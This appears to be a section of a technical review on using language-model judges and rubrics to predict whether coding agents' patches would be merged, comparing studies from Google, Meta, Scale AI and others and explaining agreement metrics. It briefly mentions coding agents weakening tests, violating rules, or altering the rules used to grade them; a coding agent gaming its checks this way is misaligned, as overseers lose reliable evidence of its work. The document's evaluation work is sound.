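*CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) reports that a judge model agreed with people less often when it used any of five earlier rubric methods than when it gave a single overall verdict. The comparison used 3,785 pairs of answers to coding tasks, such as building web pages and games, where people had chosen the better answer or called a tie. The overall verdict matched the human choice 60.4% of the time. The rubric methods, which score the answers separately and compare the totals, matched it 48.1% to 55.0% of the time, and Pathak and colleagues' method came last.

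The studies probably conflict because their human graders worked differently. Pathak and colleagues' markers followed the same rubric as the model. The people in Li and colleagues' data chose freely, while the methods relied on criteria written by a model. A rubric helps a judge apply its author's standard, so it helps predict merge decisions only if the author and the maintainer want the same things.

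Li and colleagues raised accuracy to 61.8% by asking the judge which answer better met each criterion, instead of having it score the answers separately. Their full method, which included guidance written by another model, reached 66.3%. That model had studied cases with known human preferences and noted where the judge's priorities differed from people's. The guidance alone raised the single-verdict judge from 60.4% to 64.4%, a larger gain than the criteria produced without the guidance. Anyone with past human reviews could have a model write similar guidance from them before building an elaborate rubric.

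### Scales and pairwise judging

Asking for a single score out of five is simple, but it often fails to separate patches. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave judges pairs of solutions to programming-contest problems, one that passed all the tests and one that did not. Ten judges that scored each solution separately from 1 to 5 gave both the same score in 37% to 60% of pairs. One of them, QwQ-32B, ranked 46% of the pairs correctly and 7% incorrectly, and tied the rest. Even if half of its ties counted as correct, its accuracy would be 69%, compared with 77% when it saw both solutions together.

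Pairwise judging has not always worked well. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) reports that even the best methods struggled to reach 50% accuracy when comparing generated code, and that verdicts often changed when the order of the answers changed.

Pairwise judging doesn't show whether a patch is mergeable, because the maintainer may reject even the better of two patches. It also requires more judgments. Comparing 20 agents with one another takes 190 comparisons per task, whereas grading each patch alone takes 20 judgments. Pairwise judging makes sense for choosing between two versions of an agent, but a benchmark that reports how many patches are mergeable needs a pointwise verdict.

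Yes-or-no criteria can make pointwise scores finer. The five items in the example above allow 13 different totals, compared with five on a 1-to-5 scale. The scores can also be quite repeatable. When Faros AI had its judge grade each of 400 patches five times against fixed rubrics, 275 got the same total every time. But none of these studies isolates the effect of replacing a scale with binary items.

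### How to run the judge

A judge can mark the whole rubric in one call or use a separate call for each criterion. Pathak and colleagues tried both on the Java exam. Separate calls reduced the correlation with human marks from 0.91 to 0.74, and the judge gave students an average of 11.5 fewer marks out of 35 than the human graders did. The researchers attribute the lower correlation to strictness, but taking the same number of marks off every student would have left the correlation unchanged, so the judge must also have been harsher on some answers than others. The study tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on student code. *SWE Atlas* sends one criterion at a time to a more recent judge, and a team could easily compare the two approaches on its own patches.

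The evidence on written reasoning is less direct. Jiang and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length were much better judges of correctness, with Claude 4 Sonnet averaging 80%, for example, and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet 59%. But these models differ in many other ways, and the older ones also wrote an explanation before choosing. Faros AI tested GPT-5.4 and changed only the reasoning setting. Moving from none to medium used about ten times as many output tokens, made the verdicts slightly less repeatable, and changed the average score by more than 0.10 for 107 of the 400 patches. The team kept reasoning off because it valued repeatability, and did not establish which setting was more accurate.

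Written justifications are still useful for finding faults in a rubric. At Google, the judge rejected five patches for supposed compilation errors although all five had passed their tests. The rubric required extra dependencies for a header file that the patches didn't use.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In Pathak and colleagues' experiments, the gains levelled off at three or four large models, and on the Java exam a single model with the full rubric did as well as the panel. Extra judges also can't correct a bad criterion they all apply. When Faros AI generated new rubrics for the same tasks, scores varied about four times as much as when it reran the judge on a fixed rubric. It may therefore be better to spend money on checking the rubric than on repeat runs.

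### Who should write the criteria

The maintainer is the obvious person to write the rubric, because the judge is supposed to predict the maintainer's decision. This option also takes the most time. Cognition reports spending more than 40 hours per task, which would come to over 6,000 hours for 150 tasks, although that includes building and testing the tasks as well as writing the rubrics.

Other experienced engineers can write criteria if they study the repository. For *sudo L7*, engineers at staff level or above wrote 1,287 criteria for 60 tasks, and a second engineer reviewed each task. The team then ran several agents many times to check whether each rubric covered the kinds of answers they gave. This check is useful even after expert review, because experts may not anticipate an agent's mistakes.

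A model is far cheaper, with Faros AI putting the median cost at $0.25 to generate a rubric and half a cent to judge a patch against it. The best evidence on quality comes from Shi and colleagues' main experiment, which used 115 patches for 48 bugs. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a rubric for each bug from the bug report and the golden patch, then one developer edited the draft and another checked the edits. The same model judged the patches under four conditions, and the researchers compared its verdicts with the consensus of three human raters, who considered 44 patches valid and 71 invalid. The error counts in the last three rows are calculated from the published precision and recall.

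| What the judge received | Cohen's kappa | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written rubric, edited by developers | 0.57 | 22 | 3 |
| The same rubric, unedited | 0.38 | 19 | 15 |
| Model-written rubric without a template | 0.29 | 35 | 8 |
| Golden patch and no rubric | 0.39 | 29 | 7 |

Editing prevented most of the false rejects but did not reduce false accepts. This fits the developers' edits, which were mostly deletions. They changed 44 of 50 drafts, removing needless constraints from 31 and, in ten, loosening requirements that fitted only the golden patch. The golden patch alone was about as useful to the judge as the unedited rubric.

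The experiment probably overstates the value of editing, because the human raters used the edited rubrics to reach their verdicts. The judge in the first row therefore had the same instructions as the people it was compared with. A fairer test would have maintainers decide on the patches without seeing any rubric. None of these studies does that, and none compares rubrics written by maintainers, other engineers and models on the same patches.

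Scoring the golden patch against its own rubric is an easy way to find suspicious criteria. In Faros AI's test, golden patches averaged 0.81, and 47 of the 500 scored below 0.5. A low score can mean that the rubric requires something unnecessary, that the merged code has a flaw, or that the judge made a mistake, so a person has to check. The weights need review too. Faros AI told its rubric-writing model to give tests and changelog entries the lowest weight, which would be wrong for a project whose maintainers reject untested patches.

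Editing a draft is a sensible compromise when maintainers have little time, although Shi and colleagues have not yet measured how much time it saves. However, a reviewer can easily miss what the draft leaves out. Google's developers added material to only three of the 50 drafts, which could mean that the drafts were nearly complete or that the developers concentrated on what was already there. Asking the maintainer to list the likely reasons for rejection before reading the draft would help show which explanation is right.

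## Giving the judge the repository and its maintainers' conventions

Maintainers know from working on a project that it already has, say, a duration helper. A model judge has to learn this from what it is given, which is often only the diff with a few unchanged lines around each change.

### What lies outside the diff

A judge that reads only the diff can detect a confusing name, an unhandled error or a missing test. It will miss helpers that duplicate existing ones, code elsewhere that still calls a changed function with the old arguments, and neighbouring modules that all do the same job differently from the new code.

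*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two agent-written patches that passed all their functional tests. One added an option to a filter in Jinja, a library for text templates, along with tests and documentation. Jinja's contribution guide also requires a changelog entry, which the agent left out. The other patch gave Tiktoken, which splits text into units for language models, a way to encode text in chunks. Tiktoken's existing code repairs certain malformed characters before retrying the encoder, but the new code called the encoder without that repair. A judge would need the contribution guide to object to the first patch, and would need to read the existing function and understand why the repair is there to object to the second.

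Reviewers often need to see more than one section of a diff to find a problem. In *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), experienced engineers checked 1,505 review comments on 200 pull requests and recorded how much code a reviewer had to see to make each one. One section of the diff was enough for 754 comments, 518 required the whole file, and 233 required other files or information about the pull request. Models wrote about three-quarters of the comments, so the counts may understate the kinds of problem that models rarely find.

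### What to add, and what it costs

| Added context | What it helps the judge see | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Issue text | What the patch was meant to do | Cheap, but leaves out expectations nobody wrote down |
| Surrounding files | Duplicated code, callers, local style | Longer prompts, and irrelevant code that may distract the judge |
| Contributor guides and AGENTS.md files | The project's stated rules | Rules may be outdated, or too broad for this change |
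| Past review comments | Preferences the guides omit | One reviewer's remark may not apply elsewhere |
| Tools for searching the repository | Anything the judge thinks to look for | Slower, and the judge may look in the wrong places |

An AGENTS.md file holds a project's instructions to coding agents. The judge should read the version from before the patch, because otherwise a patch could change the rules used to grade it. In benchmarks built from old pull requests, search tools and past reviews can also expose the answer, because the repository's later history contains the merged fix and the review thread may reveal the maintainer's decision. The judge should get a copy of the repository without later history, and only comments from earlier pull requests.

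### Extra context can fail to help

Two studies of automated code review tested whether models find more problems when they see more code. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) gave eight models 100 pull requests and compared their comments with those of human reviewers. With the diff and a short summary, the models found 21% to 31% of the problems the reviewers had raised. The study's overall score rewards finding the reviewers' points and penalises invented ones. All eight models scored lower when related code was added to the prompt, and also when both related code and test signatures were added. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, fell from 0.190 to 0.135 with related code and to 0.122 with both.

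Kumar concludes that models struggle to focus on the changed lines when other code surrounds them, and recommends giving them only the diff. The experiment is too narrow to support that as general advice. The prompts held only 2,000 to 2,500 tokens, a few pages of code, and the program that built them left out any file that didn't fit. It was set to give about 40% of the space to the changed code, so the added context may have pushed out parts of the diff.

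Zhang and colleagues gave models three related pieces of code, retrieved either by shared keywords or by similarity of meaning. They report that keyword retrieval cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 31%. That drop looks like a labelling error. The paper also breaks recall down by how much context each comment required, and recombining those figures gives Claude the recall that the main results list for GPT-5.2. The other four models' results are swapped too. Once each result is matched to the right model, neither retrieval method changed any model's F1 by as much as one point.

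Letting the model explore the repository had a much larger effect. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran in Claude Code, an agent that chooses which files to read, its precision rose from 8.7% to 39.9%, but its recall fell from 42.9% to 10.1%. The other four models also lost most of their recall, and their precision rose much less. A judge that reviewed patches this way would make fewer unfounded objections but overlook most of the known problems.

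In both studies, the models had to choose what to look for. Exploring the repository may help more with writing a rubric, as Faros AI's agent does, than with reviewing the patch.

### Agentic Rubrics: explore first, grade later

Researchers at Scale AI, a training data and evaluation company, tested this approach in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, January 2026). They gave an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 an issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. The agent had up to 30 turns to search the code and write a rubric. It could read the existing tests, but not the benchmark's hidden tests, the golden patch or the project's history.

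The rubric covers four axes:

- File change, with four to eight criteria on whether the edits are small, local and sufficient.
- Spec alignment, with three to six on whether the patch does what the issue asks.
- Integrity, with three to six on cheating and careless changes, such as weakened tests or needless new dependencies.
- Runtime, with three to six on whether the code looks likely to behave correctly when run.

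Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3. GPT-5, set to low reasoning effort, marks each one as met or not, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. The judge receives the issue, the patch and the rubric but not the repository, so the rubric has to include every fact about the codebase that the judge needs. The judge also doesn't run the code.

#### Choosing the best of 16 patches

For each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a coding model produced 16 patches, and the judge picked the one with the highest score. The researchers measured the percentage of tasks where the chosen patch passed the hidden tests. They repeated the experiment with a second coding model and compared the rubrics with several other ways of choosing a patch.

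| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Most similar to the other 15 patches | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a fix written by an agent | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| A model's verdict from the issue and patch alone | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Agentic rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Hidden tests, the best possible choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

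The rubric did best with both coding models. For Qwen3-32B, it achieved 63% of the possible improvement over random choice, compared with 50% for the simple verdict. The rubric's lead over the simple verdict is only 3.5 to 4 points, and the 54.2% result has a margin of ±2.2 points. The rubric led on both sets of patches, which makes a real advantage more likely, but a direct test on the same tasks would be better evidence.

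Raghavendra and colleagues also report an ROC-AUC of 0.886 for Qwen3-32B's patches. This is the probability that a random patch that passes the tests scores higher than a random patch that fails them, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. The measure pools patches from different tasks, so part of the result may come from easy tasks having both more passing patches and higher scores. The best-of-16 test avoids this because it compares patches only within a task.

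#### What access to the repository added

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rubrics from the issue alone, the result for Qwen3-32B dropped by 4.0 points to 36.6%, slightly below a simple verdict with no rubric. The result for Qwen3-Coder dropped by 1.4 points to 52.8%, which was still better than the simple verdict. So repository access clearly mattered for Qwen3-32B, while most of the gain for Qwen3-Coder came from having a rubric.

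The choice of model mattered more for writing the rubric than for applying it. On Qwen3-Coder's patches, rubrics from the strongest models gave results of about 54%, while those from Qwen3-32B gave about 43%, not far above random choice. Changing the judge from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5 at high reasoning effort raised the result only from 52.6% to 55.0%. With a limited budget, it therefore makes sense to use the stronger model to explore the code and write the rubric, which happens once per task. The costs of both steps were close to those Faros AI reported.

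Exploration also made the criteria more concrete. For one task, the criteria written without the repository called for changes to the code that handles relational operators, while those written with it called for a `visit_Compare` method in a named class. Such criteria are easy to check but can be too specific, and the prompt makes them more likely because it instructs the agent to tie each one to exact paths and symbols.

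#### When the rubric rejects a patch that passes

Some patches passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. These patches matter most for judging mergeability, because the low score may reflect a fault that the tests missed. On a subset of 100 tasks, the researchers classed 54% of the failed criteria as high utility, most often because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case. The other 46% were low utility, and included criteria that required one particular fix, repeated another criterion or contradicted the task.

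One patch was judged against both kinds of criterion. Matplotlib crashed when saving a figure with an inset plot, because the code expected a drawing object that was missing. Qwen3-32B's patch avoided the crash by returning a box of zero size. It passed the tests, but Matplotlib then ignored the inset when working out the page layout. The rubric reasonably required the fix to preserve the inset's size and position. It also required the patch to set `self.figure` in a particular method, which would have penalised a sound fix that supplied the missing object another way.

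The utility labels came from GPT-5, not a maintainer. GPT-5 had also done the grading, although for the labelling it used more reasoning effort and could see the golden patch and the tests. It may have approved objections because it shared the judge's misunderstanding, or dismissed a style rule that a maintainer would enforce. The 46% figure is evidence that rubrics of this kind need human editing, but it doesn't measure how often a maintainer would disagree with them.

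### MathlibPR: when every patch already works

*MATHLIBPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, May 2026) is a benchmark that comes much closer to a maintainer's decision, and its results are far worse. It uses pull requests from Mathlib, a library of mathematics written in the proof language Lean. Software checks every proof, so a contribution that builds is formally correct. Reviewers still decide whether it is general enough, whether it duplicates an existing result, whether it is in the right file, and whether it follows the library's naming and documentation rules.

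The benchmark has 15,895 versions of contributions, all of which build, from 12,063 pull requests. Xie and colleagues label a version merge-ready if Mathlib accepted it, which gives 11,409 examples. The 4,486 unready examples are mostly versions that were the first to build and that the author later revised, plus final versions from pull requests that Mathlib never merged.

The systems received context in three stages:

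1. The diff, the changed files, some of the files they import, and summaries of Mathlib's naming, style and documentation guides.
2. The same material plus diagnostics, such as linter messages and checks on imports and file placement.
3. All of this plus the pull request's title and description.

Each system assessed the code on eight general axes and then answered "merge-ready", "not merge-ready" or "uncertain". Four open-weight models judged the whole benchmark from the prompt alone. Two coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, could also search a copy of the repository, but not its history or the web. Because agents cost more to run, they judged only 500 merge-ready and 500 not merge-ready examples at each stage.

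| System | Ready examples recognised, stage 3 | Unready examples recognised, stage 3 | Balanced accuracy, stage 1 | Balanced accuracy, stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 92.0% | 12.0% | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Claude Code | 38.0% | 12.0% | 21.9% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 69.8% | 2.3% | 18.1% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.3% | 0.0% | 15.8% | 24.1% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the two recognition rates. A system that always answered "merge-ready" would score 50%. Most of these systems scored below that because uncertain and unusable answers count as errors. The other two open-weight models, both trained to prove theorems, rarely produced a usable review.

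Measured against Mathlib's merge outcomes, Codex wrongly approved about 83% of the unready examples, and the extra context didn't help it. DeepSeek's balanced accuracy doubled, but only because it approved more examples, both ready and unready. It rejected slightly fewer unready examples at stage 3 than at stage 1.

Xie and colleagues also paired 3,687 accepted versions with earlier versions of the same contribution. A model that can recognise improvement should usually score the accepted version higher. At stage 3, DeepSeek did so in 51.1% of the usable pairs and Qwen in 49.1%, counting ties as half. The researchers didn't run this comparison on the agents because the agents' samples contained too few pairs.

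A judge could correctly reject code for the wrong reason. In a check of 12 correct "not merge-ready" verdicts, three from each of four systems, Codex identified the reviewers' concern twice and part of it once. Claude Code identified part of it all three times. None of the six explanations from DeepSeek and the theorem-proving model Goedel matched the reviewers' concern.

### Why the two studies disagree

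The two papers differ most in what the judge had to predict. In Agentic Rubrics, the judge had to separate patches that work from patches that don't. In MathlibPR every version works, and one that isn't ready to merge may need only a better name or a more general statement. A score that is good at finding broken code could easily miss problems like these. Agentic Rubrics never compared its scores with maintainers' decisions, so its 0.886 doesn't measure how well they predict merges.

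The tasks also differ: the judge only had to rank patches in the best-of-16 test, whereas MathlibPR required a verdict. Codex looks a little better on ranking than on verdicts. Its ROC-AUC was between 0.59 and 0.63 across the three stages, so its scores were somewhat informative even though it approved nearly everything. Claude Code reached 0.66 to 0.69, but only on the roughly half of examples where it returned a usable answer. Changing the approval threshold might therefore make their verdicts more useful, but their ranking is still much weaker than the ranking Agentic Rubrics achieved against tests.

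MathlibPR also gave every system the same eight axes, whereas Agentic Rubrics has an agent first study the code and write criteria for the particular contribution. A general instruction to check for overlap with existing results is harder to follow than a criterion that names the theorem the contribution might duplicate.

The systems were far from the best available in late 2026. The open-weight models were small, and their prompts cut off long files. Xie and colleagues ran Codex with its reasoning effort set to "none". They gave Claude Code five minutes per example, and it ran out of time on 35.8% of them at stage 3. Better settings would probably remove many unusable answers, but they might not fix Codex's leniency, since almost all of its answers were valid.

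The domain may also matter, because models are trained on far more Python than Lean, and Mathlib's reviewers care about mathematical generality in a way that reviewers of most software projects don't. The merge labels are imperfect because maintainers sometimes close a pull request for reasons unrelated to its code, but removing the never-merged examples changed balanced accuracy by less than one point.

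MathlibPR's stages don't test the value of maintainers' conventions or repository access, because the prompt included the guide summaries from the start and the agents could search the code at every stage. Comparing the stages shows only that diagnostics and a description added little. A direct test, which neither study ran, would have an agent write a rubric for each Mathlib contribution, with and without the repository, and compare the scores with the merge outcomes.

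### Collecting the project's conventions

A model can misread the rules in a project's contributor guide or apply them too widely. RepoNorm, a tool built by He, Zhang and colleagues, extracts rules from guides, configuration files and workflows, and infers others from repeated patterns in the code. Before accepting a rule, it looks for counterexamples and tries to establish where the rule applies. In Jinja, for instance, it first proposed that filters that reduce a list to one value return a special "undefined" value when the list is empty. But the `sum` filter normally returns zero for an empty list, so RepoNorm narrowed the rule to filters that pick an item from the list.

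About 86% of a sample of its accepted rules were correct. The researchers gave the rules to coding agents, whose compliance with contribution requirements such as tests and changelog entries rose by 8 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model. They didn't give the rules to a judge, but their automatic checks caught 302 of 341 deliberate violations. All 39 misses were patches with misleading documentation. A script had confirmed that the documentation changed, but a person or a model would have had to read it to judge whether it was accurate.

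Anyone extracting rules from a famous project should also make sure the model reads the current guide instead of recalling an old one. The extraction prompt in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) tells the model to fetch each page in full and use no prior knowledge of the repository. Files written for coding agents also need filtering, because a judge needs only the conventions for the code. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), a study of rules files for the code editor Cursor, found that they also contained directives about the model's persona and level of detail.

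#### Learning from past reviews

Many preferences appear only in review comments. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka et al., 2026) describes Kleene, a system at the Japanese company GA technologies that turns such comments into rules. Kleene first hides a reviewer's comment and asks a model to review the same change, with the repository checked out as it was at the time. If the model doesn't raise the same point within three attempts, Kleene tries to write a rule from the comment.

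The model missed the reviewer's point in 627 of 974 recorded tests, or 64%. The tests used comments that an earlier filter had selected as worth reusing, and they ran during ordinary work, not under controlled conditions. Still, the results suggest that access to the code isn't enough for a model to identify what a team's reviewers care about.

Asada and colleagues then ran a small experiment in which Claude Opus 5 reviewed 20 constructed code changes based on five rules. Ten changes contained a problem the model should report. The other ten contained nothing to report, either because the rule didn't apply or because an exception did. The model reviewed each change under three conditions: with no extra knowledge, with the original review thread, and with the extracted rule.

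| Knowledge supplied | Problems fully identified | Unwanted demands where the rule didn't apply | Unwanted demands where an exception applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 10 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Original review thread | 8 of 10 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Extracted rule | 10 of 10 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Most of the improvement in finding problems came from the original comment, and the further gain from rewriting it as a rule could be chance. The thread also led the model to demand changes in four of the five cases covered by an exception. There are too few cases to rely on the exact counts, but the results are a good reason to include exceptions in a rule and to test the rule on patches that should pass. Kleene's checks test only whether a rule triggers a comment when it should.

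Extracted rules can also attribute claims to maintainers that they never wrote. The researchers closely examined 12 rules, in which later comments relied on 56 clauses. Only two of these clauses were explicit in the original thread. Another 38 added something to what the reviewer had written, and 16 had no source that the researchers could find. For example, one reviewer had asked for minimum and maximum lengths on a list. The rule added an explanation about the resources needed to process each item, and a later comment used that explanation to criticise different code. The added reasoning may be good engineering advice, but a judge that enforces it is no longer applying the reviewer's stated preference.

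A maintainer should therefore compare each rule with the original comment and approve it before it affects a score. The judge may still fail to follow an approved rule. In Shi and colleagues' experiment at Google, the judge overlooked or failed to apply a written requirement in 10 of the 25 patches where it disagreed with the human raters. Long lists of rules may make this worse, so it makes sense to select the few that are relevant to a patch and turn them into separate criteria.

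Some evidence from real use suggests that written conventions make automated reviews more acceptable to developers. *SGCR* (2025) reports that developers adopted 42% of the suggestions from a system grounded in project-specific rules. This was a relative improvement of 90.9% over a plain language model, which implies that they adopted about 22% of the plain model's suggestions. But developers can adopt a suggestion that they wouldn't have required before merging. None of these studies measured whether mined conventions bring a judge's verdicts closer to maintainers' decisions. A team with a set of past decisions could test this by having the judge grade the same patches with and without the rules, using only rules drawn from reviews that predate the patches.

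## Measuring the judge's agreement with human developers

Changing the rubric or giving the judge more context helps only if it brings the judge's verdicts closer to the ones developers would give. To check this, a team needs a sample of patches that developers have labelled.

### Collecting the labels

The sample should come from the agents that the judge will later score, because a judge can do well on one kind of code and badly on another. Shen (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?*, built a judge for resolutions of merge conflicts, which arise when two developers change the same lines and someone has to combine their edits. Shen first checked the judge on output from five conventional merge tools that people had already labelled, and it never accepted a resolution labelled unacceptable. Shen then used it to grade resolutions written by language models.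 Five of these were structurally broken (three didn't parse and two contained duplicate declarations), and the judge accepted four of them.

If tests run before the judge, the sample should include only patches that pass them, since the judge's verdict doesn't affect the rest. Two or more developers who know the project then label each patch independently, without seeing the judge's verdict or the agent's name. They should answer the same question as the judge and write down their reasons.

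Some labels will conflict. In the study at Google, Shi and colleagues had the raters discuss each disputed patch until they agreed. *Trace2Eval* brought in a third annotator, who read the first two annotators' scores and reasons, inspected the work, and then set a final score. Both methods produce a reference to compare the judge with, but the team should also keep the original labels, because they show how much people disagree.

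Before tuning the judge, the team sets aside part of the labelled data as a test set. Patches for the same task should all go in the same part, since they share a rubric. The team can adjust the prompt, threshold and model on the rest of the data as often as it likes, then run the judge once on the test set and report that result. *Trace2Eval* revised its judge's instructions over several rounds against human scores and seems to report agreement on the same 56 pieces of work, so its agreement figures are probably too high.

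### Accuracy, precision, recall and kappa

The Google judge's results with developer-edited rubrics, counted against the raters' consensus, make a convenient example:

| | Raters: valid | Raters: invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: valid | 41 | 22 | 63 |
| Judge: invalid | 3 | 49 | 52 |
| Total | 44 | 71 | 115 |

Accuracy is the share of the judge's verdicts that match the raters', here 90 of 115, or 78%. Precision is the share of patches approved by the judge that the raters also approved, 41 of 63, or 65%. Recall is the share of valid patches that the judge approved, 41 of 44, or 93%. The false positive rate is the share of invalid patches that the judge approved, 22 of 71, or 31%.

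Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, *pₒ*, with the agreement that would occur by chance, *pₑ*:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

The judge approved 54.8% of the patches and the raters approved 38.3%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would approve a patch 0.548 × 0.383 = 21.0% of the time and both would reject it 0.452 × 0.617 = 27.9% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 48.9%, and kappa is (0.783 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489), or about 0.57.

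For graded scores, researchers often report a correlation, which measures whether the judge's scores rise and fall with people's. Correlation doesn't reveal a constant offset. A judge that always gave two points more than people would correlate with them perfectly but pass too many patches at any fixed threshold. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study outside software, found that 36 of 54 judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those 36 also met its kappa-based standard for human-level agreement.

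Precision and kappa depend on the share of patches that are valid. If 23% of the patches in the example had been valid instead of 38%, a judge with the same error rates would have had a precision of 48% and a kappa of 0.47. Kappa can also be very low when one outcome is rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tested judges on rule violations by coding agents, reports kappas at or just below zero for two rare kinds of violation, despite high raw agreement. A few disagreements on the rare cases were enough to cause this. Kappas from different datasets are therefore hard to compare unless the studies also publish the underlying counts.

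### Meta's judge and the value of rejecting everything

*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent at Meta that fixes failing tests. Before a patch goes to an engineer, a judge based on a Llama model predicts whether the engineer would find it acceptable. The judge's prompt includes ten examples each of acceptable and unacceptable patches. To evaluate the judge, engineers labelled 244 of the agent's patches, 57 as acceptable and 187 as unacceptable.

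A judge that rejected every patch would agree with the engineers on 187 of 244 patches (76.6% accuracy). Its kappa would be 0, because the agreement expected by chance would also be 76.6%.

Meta's judge correctly rejected 72 patches and wrongly rejected 11, so it must have accepted the other 46 acceptable patches and the other 115 unacceptable ones. Its accuracy was 48.4%, far below what it would have scored by rejecting every patch, and its kappa was about 0.12.

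Maddila and colleagues emphasise that the judge's rejections were reliable, with 72 of 83 (86.7%) correct. (The paper's results table lists this figure under acceptable patches, but the counts in the text show that it belongs to the rejections.) This is only about 10 percentage points better than rejecting patches at random, which would have been correct 76.6% of the time. Filtering with the judge raised the share of acceptable patches from 23.4% to 28.6%.

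The judge could still be useful to Meta, which wanted to save engineers from reading poor patches. It removed about a third of them, along with 11 good ones. But in a benchmark that relied on the judge, 66% of the agent's patches would have counted as acceptable, when the engineers accepted 23%. In production, engineers merged 25.5% of the 1,589 patches the agent published over three months. Maddila and colleagues partly credit the judge, but they don't report what would have happened without it.

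### Equal kappas, opposite errors

Shen's merge-conflict judge, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, approved 117 of 292 resolutions. People had found all 117 acceptable, so its precision was 100%. But it rejected 64 others that people had accepted, so its recall was 64.6%. The kappas for Meta's judge and Shen's in this table are calculated from the published counts.

| Judge | Accuracy | Kappa | False accepts | False rejects |
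|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maddila and colleagues (Meta) | 48.4% | 0.12 | 115 of 187 unacceptable | 11 of 57 acceptable |
| Shi and colleagues (Google) | 78.3% | 0.57 | 22 of 71 invalid | 3 of 44 valid |
| Shen (merge conflicts) | 78.1% | 0.58 | 0 of 111 unacceptable | 64 of 181 acceptable |

Kappa doesn't show whether a judge accepts too much or too little. The Google judge and the merge-conflict judge have almost the same accuracy and kappa, but the Google judge accepted more than human raters did, and the merge-conflict judge accepted less. The Google judge rated 55% of patches valid, compared with 38% for the raters. The merge-conflict judge rated 40% of resolutions acceptable, compared with 62% for people.

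The merge-conflict judge is strict partly because of its instructions. It was told to decide whether the candidate acceptably matched the meaning of the developer's resolution, whereas the human labels recorded whether the candidate was desirable. The judge could therefore reject a sound resolution that humans had labeled desirable if it differed from the developer's. Shen treats the judge's scores as conservative lower bounds because the judge made no false accepts. That interpretation holds for the merge tools' output, but it is less certain for code written by language models, given the four broken resolutions the judge later accepted.

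A team can often trade false accepts for false rejects, or the reverse, by moving the threshold or rewording the prompt, so it should decide beforehand which kind of error is worse. False rejects matter less in a filter that saves reviewers' time, provided enough good patches get through. In a benchmark, both kinds distort the score.

### Patches that people also disputed

Before discussion, the three raters in the Google study agreed on 81 of the 115 patches. Their agreement on the full set was 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows for more than two raters. Of the judge's 25 errors, 15 were on the 34 patches the raters had disagreed on.

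On the 81 patches where the experts were unanimous, the judge made eight false accepts and two false rejects, for a kappa of 0.75. On the disputed patches, it made 14 false accepts and one false reject, and matched the final consensus only 56% of the time. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge tends to fail on patches that experts also find hard.

They also sorted the raters' disputes and the judge's errors by cause:

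| Cause | Raters' disputes | Judge's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or misapplying a requirement in the rubric | 15 | 10 |
| Whether to accept unnecessary changes | 9 | 9 |
| Unclear or incomplete rubric | 8 | 6 |
| Whether the patch works | 2 | 0 |

The causes are similar, but 15 of the 34 disputes arose because a rater had missed or misapplied part of the rubric, which discussion could correct, rather than from a difference in taste. The raters eventually rejected 25 of the disputed patches, and the judge approved 14 of those. A dispute between raters therefore doesn't excuse the judge's error, because the raters may have been able to find the right answer once they discussed the patch.

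The judge's rejections were much more reliable than its approvals, with 49 of its 52 rejections matching the consensus. Shi and colleagues also ran the judge on all 504 generated patches that had passed their tests, and it rejected 219. Since it wrongly accepts far more patches than it wrongly rejects, more than 219 were probably invalid.

All of these results come from bugs that automated tools found in Google's own code, and the raters were study authors, not the code's owners.

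### Where agreement is weakest

The Google judge had a single question to answer, mostly about whether the fix was sound. *Trace2Eval* is more informative about separate qualities, because two people and a judge scored the same 56 pieces of work from 0 to 2 on 11 dimensions. These are the two main measures of correctness and all five measures of code quality:

| Dimension | Kappa between the two people | Kappa between judge and people | Kappa between judge and final reference |
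|---|---|---|---|
| Code runs properly | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Requirements implemented | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Architecture | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Time and memory use | 0.41 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Cost of repairing defects | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Robustness | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Readability | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Readability has the lowest agreement, both between the two people and between the judge and the reference, even though every readability score from the judge was within one point of the reference. When nearly everything receives the same score, most of the information is in the few scores that differ, and the two people disagreed on those, as did the judge and the reference. Architecture is an exception among the quality dimensions, in that the judge agreed with each person about as well as the two people agreed with each other.

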